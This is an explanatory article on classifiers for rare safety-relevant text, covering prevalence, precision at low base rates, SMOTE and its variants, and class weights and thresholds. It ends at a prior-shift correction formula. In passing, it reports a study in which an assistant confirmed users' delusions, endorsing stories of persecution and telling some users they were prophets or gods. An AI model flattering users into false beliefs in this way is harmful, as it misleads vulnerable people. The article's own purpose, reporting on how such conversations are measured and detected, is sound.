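# Oversampling, Class Weights and LLM-Written Examples for Detecting Rare Categories in Safety-Relevant Text

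## Why are rare categories hard to detect?

A text classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category. Online platforms and AI companies run classifiers on public posts, the messages people send to chatbots and the chatbots' replies to find threats, suicidal intent, hate speech and similar material. A classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model is called a guard model. Almost all of the text these classifiers read is harmless. The category they look for, called the rare class, may account for one text in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and that imbalance causes problems both in training and in use.

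Work on imbalanced classification is decades old and deals mostly with tables of numbers, such as medical measurements. The standard remedies add examples of the rare class to the training data, or give more weight to missed examples of that class during training. Engineers can now also use large language models to write plausible new examples.

### How rare the categories are

Prevalence is the share of all texts a classifier processes in deployment that belong to the rare class. Companies that publish it count different things, such as messages, users or prompts. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The shares are higher among weekly users, of whom about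 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo cited a company figure of about 18 billion messages a week, so even 0.01% equals 1.8 million messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported rates of the same order of magnitude in older OpenAI data, with self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

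In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be roughly 76,000 conversations of the first kind and 300,000 of the second daily. The rates also varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, against under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. The imbalance is therefore far milder for a detector that reads only conversations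 about relationships and lifestyle.

On social media, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram for the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) put hate speech at 0.03% of content views on Facebook. These figures cover only the violating content that people see "because we missed it", as Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) puts it, so a classifier that processes posts before any removal receives more violating content. Counts without a denominator are even less useful. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for that count.

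These prevalence figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. The companies measure prevalence with classifiers and human reviewers, who both make mistakes, and at these rates small mistakes matter. If the true prevalence is 0.01% and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.01% of the traffic, the estimate doubles. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change its figures significantly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed several rises in prevalence largely to new reviewer training and review workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

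### What goes wrong in training

By default, classifiers are trained to minimize total error, which rare categories barely affect. If 400 of a million training messages are about self-harm, a classifier that flags nothing is right 99.96% of the time. The mammography data behind SMOTE, the best-known method for creating synthetic examples, had the same problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy on those data, while always predicting the majority class gave 97.68%.

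This behaviour is correct for a learner that aims to make as few errors as possible. Such a learner should flag a text only if the text more likely than not belongs to the rare class. At 0.04% prevalence, there are 2,499 other messages for every message about self-harm, so flagging a given wording reduces the error count only if that wording is more than 2,499 times as frequent among self-harm messages as among the rest. Even if "I can't do this any more" were a hundred times as frequent among self-harm messages, not flagging it would still minimise errors.

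The word "imbalance" covers two separate difficulties. The first is scarcity, a shortage of examples to learn from. If 0.04% of messages concern self-harm, labellers who read 10,000 random messages will find about four, and they would have to read about 250,000 to find a hundred. With so few examples, a classifier can easily learn to treat the habits of particular writers as signs of the category. Effort, money or generated text can reduce scarcity.

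Changing the training set doesn't change how rare a category is in real traffic. A company with 50,000 excellent examples of self-harm messages still has to run its classifier on traffic where 9,996 of every 10,000 messages are about something else. Extra examples help only to the extent that they teach the classifier to separate the classes better.

Detection depends as much on how well the classes separate as on the ratio between them. Intharah and colleagues list overlap between classes, noisy and borderline examples, and small disjuncts (rare sub-types within a class) among the difficulties that the imbalance ratio does not capture. In text, overlap mostly comes from hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording. For example, a nurse's question about overdose symptoms shares many words with a message from someone planning an overdose. *PIDS-Bench*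 (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a language model), reports a similar problem in a simple word-frequency model. The model gave some of its heaviest weights to "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines", which are common in ordinary requests, and the benchmark links these words to the model's tendency to flag harmless text.

Overlap and low prevalence make each other's effects worse. Suppose 1% of harmless messages look like self-harm messages. A test set that is half self-harm would have only one lookalike for every 100 real cases, so the problem would be easy to miss. In real traffic, where 0.04% of messages are self-harm, lookalikes would outnumber real cases by 25 to 1.

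A rare class can contain sub-types that are even rarer. Sharma and colleagues' examples of severe reality distortion included conversations in which the assistant endorsed stories of surveillance and persecution, and others in which it assured users that they were prophets or gods. Their analysis drew 132 cluster descriptions from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, or about 55 conversations per cluster. A training set of a hundred examples would contain some of these patterns once and many not at all. A classifier trained on it can do well on the class as a whole and still miss every case of one sub-type.

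### How to measure a detector

The system flags every text that the classifier scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of rare-class texts that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all other texts that it flags. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, and found that some models identified safe content accurately but did not reliably detect unsafe content.

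Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class on its own, so neither changes when the rare class becomes rarer, provided the texts within each class stay the same. Precision, the share of flagged texts that do belong to the rare class, does change. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives the relation. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

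$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Among one million messages at 0.04% prevalence, 400 belong to the rare class. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 360 of them, along with 9,996 of the other 999,600 messages. Its precision would be 360 out of 10,356, or about 3.5%, so a reviewer would open about 29 messages to find one real case. On a test set with equal numbers from both classes, the same classifier would have a precision of 98.9%.

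| Prevalence | Rare-class texts per million | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.04% | 400 | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% | 0.07 |

F1, in the last column, is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. It is high only when both are high, and it falls as prevalence falls because precision does. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not useful here because at 0.04% prevalence this classifier scores 99.0%, slightly lower than a classifier that never flags anything.

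Equivalently, the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of the rare class in the traffic multiplied by $R/F$. If the rare class becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate must fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions has 47.6% precision when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, the defence must interrupt just 0.1% of benign interactions to reach 47.4% precision. For the self-harm example, even 50% precision at 90% recall would require a false positive rate of 0.036%, or one mistake in about 2,800 harmless messages.

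The precision of trained detectors also falls as the category becomes rarer. On *PIDS-Bench*, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa had an implied precision of 89.3% when one text in ten was an injection, 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. The choice between two detectors can also depend on prevalence. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, an ensemble of image detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision was 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for the single detector.

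Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Removing content is a more serious step. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025, its mistaken removals amounted to fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced, but about one in every ten removals.

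A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts actually belong to the rare class. For example, one in five of the texts given a probability of 0.2 should belong to it. Calibration is different from ranking, because halving every calibrated score keeps the texts in the same order but makes the probabilities too low.

### ROC-AUC or PR-AUC?

Two common measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, summarise the ranking across all thresholds. ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rare-class text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, or the average precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that scores at random gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 whatever the prevalence, and a PR-AUC equal to the prevalence.

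Many researchers consider PR-AUC the better measure when classes are imbalanced. *LIUBoost* (2017) gives the usual reason, which is that a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false positive rate. In the example above, 9,996 false flags add only one percentage point to that rate. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that PR-AUC and ROC-AUC rank two models the same way whenever one model's curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, PR-AUC favours the model that does better at low false positive rates.

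McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general claim is wrong. They write both areas in the same form, with $t$ the score of a randomly drawn rare-class text and $F(t)$ the false positive rate at that threshold:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right].$$

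Apart from the fixed factor for prevalence, the only difference is that PR-AUC divides by the share of all texts that score above $t$. That share is small at the top of the ranking, so PR-AUC gives mistakes there more weight. Correcting one wrongly ordered pair of neighbours raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is nearer the top. The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC when missed cases are the main worry or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and PR-AUC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

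A further theorem supplies the condition about fairness. If the rare class is sufficiently rarer in one group than in another, and the classifier is calibrated on the first group, the correction that most improves PR-AUC will almost surely be in the second. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting models by PR-AUC worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but leaned toward the theorem's prediction as the gap widened. The same team searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeat the claim for PR-AUC, 167 of them without citation.

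The claim for PR-AUC therefore does not hold as a general rule. But the advice to use ROC-AUC whenever misses are serious is harder to follow for safety text, because it assumes that reviewers can handle the number of texts flagged at a low threshold. At 0.04% prevalence, even a 1% false positive rate gives them too many false positives. The thresholds they could work with may lie in the leftmost thousandth of the ROC curve, and ROC-AUC averages over the whole curve. PR-AUC gives more weight to thresholds near that range, but only on a test set with realistic prevalence, and *Resolving power* cautions that the estimated curve is imprecise when samples are small and the imbalance is strong. Recall and false positive rate at the intended threshold are more useful than either area, since precision at any prevalence can be calculated from them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends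 reporting that precision over a plausible range of prevalences, because the true prevalence is seldom known.

### The families of remedies

Intharah and colleagues distinguish four families of remedies. Data-level methods change the training set by dropping examples of the common class, copying examples of the rare one or, like SMOTE, creating new ones by interpolating between existing examples. Algorithm-level methods keep the data unchanged and raise the penalty for missing a rare-class text or move the decision threshold. Ensembles combine either approach with many classifiers trained on different samples or in sequence. Hybrids mix methods from several families. For text, a language model can also write new rare-class examples, and engineers can search real traffic for cases that random sampling would take too long to find.

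## How do SMOTE and other oversampling methods work?

Random oversampling, the simplest method, copies randomly chosen rare-class examples, with repeats allowed, until the class reaches a chosen share of the training set. Random undersampling instead deletes randomly chosen examples of the common class. To balance a training set with 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages, oversampling adds 9,800 copies of threats, so each threat appears about 99 times. Undersampling deletes 9,800 harmless messages, which leaves 200 texts.

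Undersampling therefore discards most of the hard negatives, and the result depends on which 100 harmless messages are kept. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, note that training several classifiers on different undersampled sets and combining them reduces this variability. Copying the rare examples keeps every message but adds no new information, and it can make a classifier fit the copied examples too closely.

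In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) illustrated that overfitting with a decision tree, which classifies data through a series of yes-or-no questions. In their mammography data, three rare-class examples lay in a region that the tree assigned to the common class. When these examples were copied, the tree drew small, separate boxes around them but still assigned the space between the boxes to the common class. Chawla and colleagues put new examples in the gaps to make the rare-class regions larger.

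### SMOTE step by step

SMOTE treats each example as a list of numbers, and so as a point in space. To make one new example, the algorithm:

1. takes a rare-class example $x_i$, the seed;
2. finds the five rare-class examples nearest to it in straight-line distance;
3. picks one of those neighbours, $x_j$, at random;
4. draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and places the new example that fraction of the way from the seed to the neighbour.

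As an equation,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i).$$

Suppose the seed is (2, 1), the neighbour is (4, 5) and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The difference between the two points is (2, 4), a quarter of it is (0.5, 1), and the new point is (2.5, 2). SMOTE labels it as rare-class without any further check. At an oversampling rate of 200%, SMOTE creates two new points from every seed. At rates below 100%, it uses only a random subset of the rare class as seeds.

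The 2002 paper is inconsistent about where the new point goes. The text places it on the line segment between the two examples, but the pseudo-code draws a separate random number for each feature. With 0.25 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second, the point above would land at (2.5, 4), which is off the line. Blagus and Lusa use one random number per point, which keeps it on the segment.

SMOTE looks for neighbours only within the rare class, so a line segment between two threats can pass through a cluster of harmless messages. *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE* (2017) makes a related criticism, that SMOTE generates as many new points from seeds far from the class boundary as from seeds close to it.

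### The 2002 experiments

Chawla and colleagues tested SMOTE on nine datasets, none of them text. The smallest rare class was 41 oil slicks among 937 satellite image regions. The most imbalanced dataset, from a simulation of a can being crushed, had 8,360 rare-class examples among 443,872, or 1.9%. That share is still 47 times the 0.04% prevalence of self-harm prompts in OpenAI's older data.

The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on data treated with SMOTE and undersampling: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and Ripper, which learns lists of rules. Two of the baselines were the same learners with undersampling alone and Ripper with varying penalties for errors. The third was Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with the assumed frequency of the rare class set at up to 50 times that of the common class. For each level of SMOTE, they removed more and more of the common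 class and trained a new classifier each time. Each classifier gave one point on a ROC curve, so the points on a curve come from different training sets rather than different thresholds on one model.

Chawla and colleagues compared the ROC curves by drawing their convex hull, the outer boundary around all the points. A classifier inside the hull is never the best choice, whatever the prevalence and however the two kinds of error are weighted. SMOTE with undersampling usually supplied most of the points on the hull, and by the paper's count it was best in all but 4 of 48 experiments. Naive Bayes beat SMOTE with C4.5 on a diabetes dataset, and plain undersampling beat SMOTE with Ripper on the oil slick dataset. SMOTE did no better than undersampling on census data, where some features of the rare class varied widely. The team suspected that synthetic points had landed among the common class's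 examples and caused false positives.

The paper gives ROC-AUC for C4.5 on eight of the datasets. The best SMOTE setting beat plain undersampling on all eight, but only by 0.001 to 0.008. On mammography, for example, the AUC was 0.933 with SMOTE and 0.926 with undersampling. The comparison also somewhat favors SMOTE, because it uses the best of several SMOTE levels but only one undersampling curve. On the oil slick dataset, four of the five SMOTE levels scored below undersampling.

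Chawla and colleagues also tested the easiest alternative, moving the decision threshold, but on only one dataset, in which 29% of the examples belonged to the smaller class. SMOTE with undersampling performed better on that dataset. SMOTE does much less well in later benchmarks with stronger learners.

### Six choices, and three ways to change them

Intharah and colleagues divide the SMOTE rule into six choices: which examples act as seeds, how many points each seed produces, which neighbour each seed is paired with, where the new point lands, what the algorithm removes afterwards, and when the whole procedure runs. SMOTE uses the simplest option for each, and three well-known variants change some of these choices.

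| Choice | SMOTE | Borderline-SMOTE | ADASYN | SMOTE with Tomek links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Every rare-class example | Only examples near the class boundary | Same | Same |
| Amount | Equal for all seeds | Same | More for seeds with many common-class neighbours | Same |
| Neighbour | One of the five nearest in the rare class | May also come from the common class (version 2) | Same | Same |
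| Placement | Anywhere on the segment | Seed's half of the segment if the neighbour is common-class (version 2) | Same | Same |
| Filtering | None | Same | Same | Removes Tomek links |
| When it runs | Once, before training | Same | Same | Same |

Borderline-SMOTE looks at each rare-class example's nearest neighbours in the whole training set. Under the rule given in *Survey of resampling techniques for improving classification performance in unbalanced datasets* (2016), an example is noise if all of those neighbours belong to the common class, and safe if fewer than half do. The algorithm uses only the remaining examples as seeds. Its second version can also step toward a common-class neighbour, but at most halfway, according to *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025). If (4, 5) in the earlier example were a harmless message, the new point could get no further than (3, 3).

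ADASYN, short for adaptive synthetic sampling, keeps the seeds but shares out the new points unequally. If $r_i$ is the proportion of common-class examples among the nearest neighbours of seed $i$, and $G$ is the total number of points to create, the seed receives

$$g_i = G\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

Suppose the method has to create 100 points from three seeds, each with five neighbours. If the first seed has four common-class neighbours, the second has one and the third has none, the method creates 80 points from the first seed, 20 from the second and none from the third.

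If all five nearest neighbours of a threat are harmless messages, Borderline-SMOTE excludes it as noise, while ADASYN gives it the largest share of synthetic examples. Neither method distinguishes a labelling mistake, which should be removed, from the only example of a rare sub-type, which is the most valuable text in the set.

A Tomek link is a pair of examples from different classes that are each other's nearest neighbour. Such pairs arise where the classes overlap or where a label is wrong. SMOTE with Tomek links runs SMOTE, then deletes the linked pairs, which removes some of the synthetic points that landed among the common class. In safety text it may also delete real threats along with the harmless messages that most resemble them.

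Newer variants change more choices at once, which makes it hard to say what caused any improvement. Intharah and colleagues coded 36 variants and found that the average number of changes per method rose from 1.7 in 2002–2009 to 3.6 since 2018. None of these methods generates text. All but three produce only tables of numbers, and the other three handle time series and images.

### What lies between two texts?

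To apply SMOTE to text, an engineer first has to turn each text into a vector of numbers. The oldest way is to count how many times the text uses each word in the vocabulary. The vector halfway between "I will find you" and "I will hurt you" then has one "I", one "will", one "you", half a "find" and half a "hurt", which no message can have. Rounding doesn't help much, since it gives back one of the original vectors or one with both verbs or neither, and word counts don't record the word order needed to rebuild a sentence.

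The problem is harder to see in TF-IDF vectors, where fractions are normal. TF-IDF multiplies each word's count by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents, and the vector is usually then scaled to length 1. But a point between two texts has a non-zero value for every word that occurs in either, as if someone had pasted the two messages together. If the original vectors have length 1, the new one is also shorter than they are, unless the software rescales it. For two texts with no words in common, the midpoint has length 0.71.

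With a linear classifier, which multiplies each word's value by a learned weight and adds up the results, such points teach very little. The score of a new point is the same mixture as the point itself:

$$w \cdot x_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,w \cdot x_i + \lambda\,w \cdot x_j.$$

If the classifier already scores both parents comfortably as threats, it does the same for everything between them. SMOTE should then behave much like copying, and it does in *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification* (Avela and Ilmonen, 2025), which trained linear classifiers (support vector machines) on TF-IDF vectors of news texts. One of the paper's three main measures was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of other texts that the classifier correctly leaves alone. In ten comparisons of balanced accuracy on categories that made up less than 1.5% of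 the training texts, SMOTE and plain copying never differed by more than 0.017, and in several they tied to three decimals.

Sentence embeddings are vectors that a language model computes from whole texts, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Interpolation makes more sense with these vectors, because a point between two threats may well lie in a region of threatening texts. But the point may not correspond to any sentence, since there are only so many texts of a given length and most of the space between their vectors is empty. Its label is also uncertain, because a harmless message about a school and a former partner could lie between a threat against a school and a threat against a former partner. An engineer can't check the label by reading the new example, because it is a list of numbers.

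### Why high dimension hurts

Text vectors are long, with one number for each vocabulary word in TF-IDF and commonly hundreds or thousands of numbers in embeddings, while the rare class may have only a hundred examples. Blagus and Lusa studied SMOTE under similar conditions, using simulated data and measurements of gene activity in breast tumours.

They proved that synthetic examples have the same mean as the real rare-class examples but only two-thirds of the variance. The proof assumes that a seed and its neighbour are independent, with equal means and variances, which their simulations found to be roughly true in high dimension. The result then follows from the SMOTE equation. A new value is $(1-\lambda)x_i + \lambda x_j$, so its variance is

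$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\big]\,\sigma^2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma^2.$$

Since synthetic examples don't move the class mean, they teach almost nothing new to a classifier that compares class means, but they make one that estimates each class's spread underestimate the spread of the rare class. Synthetic examples are also correlated with each other and with the real examples they were made from. A thousand of them therefore carry far less information than a thousand new observations, and statistical tests on the enlarged data give p-values that are too small.

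The smaller variance also distorts distances. Suppose a test example comes from the same distribution as the training data and has $p$ features. Its expected squared distance is $2p\sigma^2$ to a real example and $\tfrac{5}{3}p\sigma^2$ to a synthetic one. With few features, this difference is small compared with the random variation in distances. The difference grows faster than the variation as features are added, so with many features nearly every synthetic example is closer than nearly every real one. In a simulation where the classes did not differ, every test example's nearest neighbour was synthetic once there were 300 features.

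This badly harms nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new example the most common label among the training examples closest to it. One of the tumour datasets had 22,283 features and 247 samples, of which 14% belonged to the rarer class. Without any correction, a classifier using five neighbours correctly classified 97% of the common class and 26% of the rare class. After SMOTE, it correctly classified 13% of the common class and 98% of the rare class, because it assigned almost everything to the rare class, and its ROC-AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Moving the threshold instead gave 79% and 71%, and undersampling raised ROC-AUC to 0.86. SMOTE did help nearest-neighbour classifiers when Blagus and Lusa first reduced the data to the 40 most informative features. For most other classifiers in the high-dimensional simulations, SMOTE made almost no difference.

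How far this carries over to text depends on how similar neighbouring texts are. If the values of a seed and its neighbour have correlation $\rho$, the factor of two-thirds becomes $(2+\rho)/3$. For near-duplicates, $\rho$ is close to 1, so the synthetic points keep nearly all the original variance but are little more than copies. Embeddings of messages on one subject probably fall between this case and $\rho = 0$, since their features are far from independent. Results from 2013 on gene data with simple classifiers don't establish how much SMOTE distorts these embeddings.

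### Attempts to repair SMOTE for text

One option is to train on the new points even though they are not texts. Choudhary, Thiels and Salehinejad (2025), in *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models*, applied SMOTE to embeddings of film reviews and news articles. They removed examples to create imbalance, varied the size of the smaller class from 8 to 1,024, and trained a small neural network on the vectors. SMOTE consistently gave higher accuracy than the untreated data, though the gain was smaller on the four-class news set. It also beat a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new vectors. The results are hard to apply to rare categories because the test sets were balanced. On a balanced test set, a classifier gains accuracy by predicting the smaller class more often, and a lower threshold might have had the same effect.

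*SMOTExT* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) turns the interpolated point back into text. The method computes a 4,096-number embedding for each of two texts and mixes the embeddings as in SMOTE. xRAG, a model built to let a language model read a document compressed into a single vector, then writes a paraphrase as if the mixed vector represented a real document.

The result is readable text that a person can inspect. In the paper's main example, one parent describes a 24-year-old man with a sore throat and the other a 78-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and a past heart attack. The output describes a 72-year-old with chest pain, high cholesterol and a history of smoking, none of which appear in either parent. A physician judged the case realistic. But the language model supplied those details, so the text reflects what the model tends to generate as well as what the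 two parents have in common.

In their abstract, Bystroński and colleagues describe the evidence for SMOTExT as only qualitative, but the paper includes one small test. They trained a classifier on 1,000 newsgroup posts from topics they had chosen to be easy to tell apart. Adding 2,600 generated posts raised F1, averaged over the topics, from 0.838 to 0.840, a gain that could easily be noise. Training on the generated posts alone gave 0.804. The test also concerned a shortage of data rather than a rare class, so it doesn't show whether SMOTExT helps with rare classes.

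Avela and Ilmonen start from a different defect: interpolation never adds new words, whereas a real sample gains vocabulary as it grows. By Heaps' law, a text of $A$ words contains about $kA^{\theta}$ distinct ones. Avela and Ilmonen estimated $\theta$ at 0.378 for their news data, which means that doubling the text adds about 30% more distinct words. Many of these new words already occur in the other class. When Avela and Ilmonen doubled a sample of headlines about trade, 211 new words appeared, 156 of which were already in a sample of headlines on other subjects.

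Their method, extrapolated Markov chain oversampling, borrows such words. It writes a document one word at a time and chooses each word according to how often it follows the previous one. For a word $i$ that occurs in the rare class, the weight of a different word $j$ coming next is

$$C^{\text{rare}}_{ij} + \gamma\,C^{\text{common}}_{ij},$$

where each $C$ counts how often $j$ follows $i$ in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how much the common class contributes. After a word found only in the common class, the chain returns to the rare-class vocabulary. If real threats contain "bring knife" and harmless messages contain "bring hammer", the method can write a threat with a hammer in it. It can just as well write one with a cake.

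They tested it on Reuters articles, HuffPost news items and newsgroup posts, treating each category in turn as the rare class. The table gives their average results for Reuters categories that made up less than 1.5% of the training texts, after oversampling had raised the category to 20%. Easy Data Augmentation edits real texts by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, articles | F1, articles | Balanced accuracy, headlines | F1, headlines |
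|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 0.656 | 0.376 | 0.619 | 0.300 |
| Copying | 0.713 | 0.487 | 0.683 | 0.403 |
| SMOTE | 0.713 | 0.487 | 0.683 | 0.404 |
| Easy Data Augmentation | 0.717 | 0.482 | 0.678 | 0.346 |
| Markov chain, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.809 | 0.465 | 0.746 | 0.250 |
| Markov chain, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.815 | 0.436 | 0.750 | 0.219 |

The Markov chain does clearly better on balanced accuracy but worse on F1. On headlines, its F1 is lower than with no oversampling. The borrowed words raise recall, but they also lead the classifier to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of the rare class, which lowers precision.

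For detecting rare categories, that trade is worse than balanced accuracy suggests. Avela and Ilmonen also trained a small neural network on the headlines. Oversampling with the Markov chain doubled its average recall from 21% to 42%, but also raised its average false positive rate from about 0.1% to 1.4%. At a prevalence of 0.04%, precision would be roughly 8% without oversampling and 1% with it.

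## How do class weights and decision thresholds work?

An engineer can also address a rare class without adding texts, either by giving errors on that class a higher weight during training or by moving the decision threshold. Both methods let the engineer specify how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. They are interchangeable for an ideal classifier but not for neural networks.

### When is a flag worth its cost?

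Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $c_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If a text belongs to the rare class with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$, and ignoring it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when

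$$p \ge \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision threshold is 0.5, which minimises errors but flags almost nothing when the category is rare. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/51, about 2%.

Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, but the costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a widely used credit dataset whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. In content review, correct flags also have a cost, because moderators spend time on real threats as well as false alarms. If every review costs 1 and a miss costs 50, including this cost raises the threshold only slightly, from 1/51 to 1/50. The difference would be larger if a miss cost only two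 or three times as much as a review.

Every decision threshold implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a suicide threat than to raise a false alarm, even though nobody can measure that difference exactly. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad.

### Weights, copies and thresholds

A learner adjusts its model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. With a weight $w$ on the rare class, the total loss is

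$$L = w \sum_{\text{rare}} \ell_i + \sum_{\text{other}} \ell_i.$$

If $w$ is a whole number, the weighted loss equals the loss on a training set in which every rare example appears $w$ times. Random oversampling gives the same total on average. For the training set of 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages, a weight of 99 therefore gives the same expected loss as copying threats until the two classes are the same size.

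Weighting and copying can still affect training differently, because neural networks learn from small batches of examples. A heavily weighted threat causes one very large adjustment when it appears in a batch, while copies spread the same total over many batches. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) notes that large weights can make training unstable, especially when the imbalance is extreme.

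Weights are also equivalent to a moved threshold. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If a text's true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected weighted loss is $-wp\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. It is smallest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the predicted odds by $w$, so a weight of 50 with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same texts as no weight with a threshold of 1/51. Elkan proved that sampling can achieve the same effect if an engineer keeps all the rare examples and multiplies the number of common ones by $c_{\text{FA}}/c_{\text{miss}}$. At a cost ratio of 50, the 9,900 harmless messages would shrink to 198. Ling and Sheng (2008) conclude in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that class frequencies and costs are interchangeable.

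Balancing the classes therefore affects how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm, even if nobody intends it to. If the original training set has the same prevalence as real traffic, balancing it and keeping the threshold at 0.5 treats a miss as equal to 99 false alarms at 1% prevalence. At 0.04% prevalence, a miss is treated as equal to 2,499 false alarms, a ratio few teams would choose deliberately.

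Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then choosing the threshold. If the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm later changes, the threshold can be changed without retraining the model. Intharah and colleagues also conclude that resampling damages calibration. If the model's probabilities are unreliable, an engineer can try many thresholds on held-out parts of the training data and keep the one with the lowest weighted total of errors. Ling and Sheng note that this only requires the model to rank texts well.

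### Correcting scores for a different prevalence

A classifier trained on balanced classes produces probabilities that are right for a world in which half of all texts belong to the rare class. Bayes' rule shows how to convert them. The odds that a text $x$ belongs to the rare class are

$$\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid x)}{P(\text{other}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid\text{rare})}{P(x\mid\text{other})}.$$

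Under prior shift, only the prevalence $\pi$ changes between training and deployment. The second fraction stays the same, so the correction is to divide by the training odds of the rare class and multiply by the deployment odds:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{deployment}} = \text{odds}_{\text{predicted}} \times \frac{\pi_d/(1-\pi_d)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}.$$

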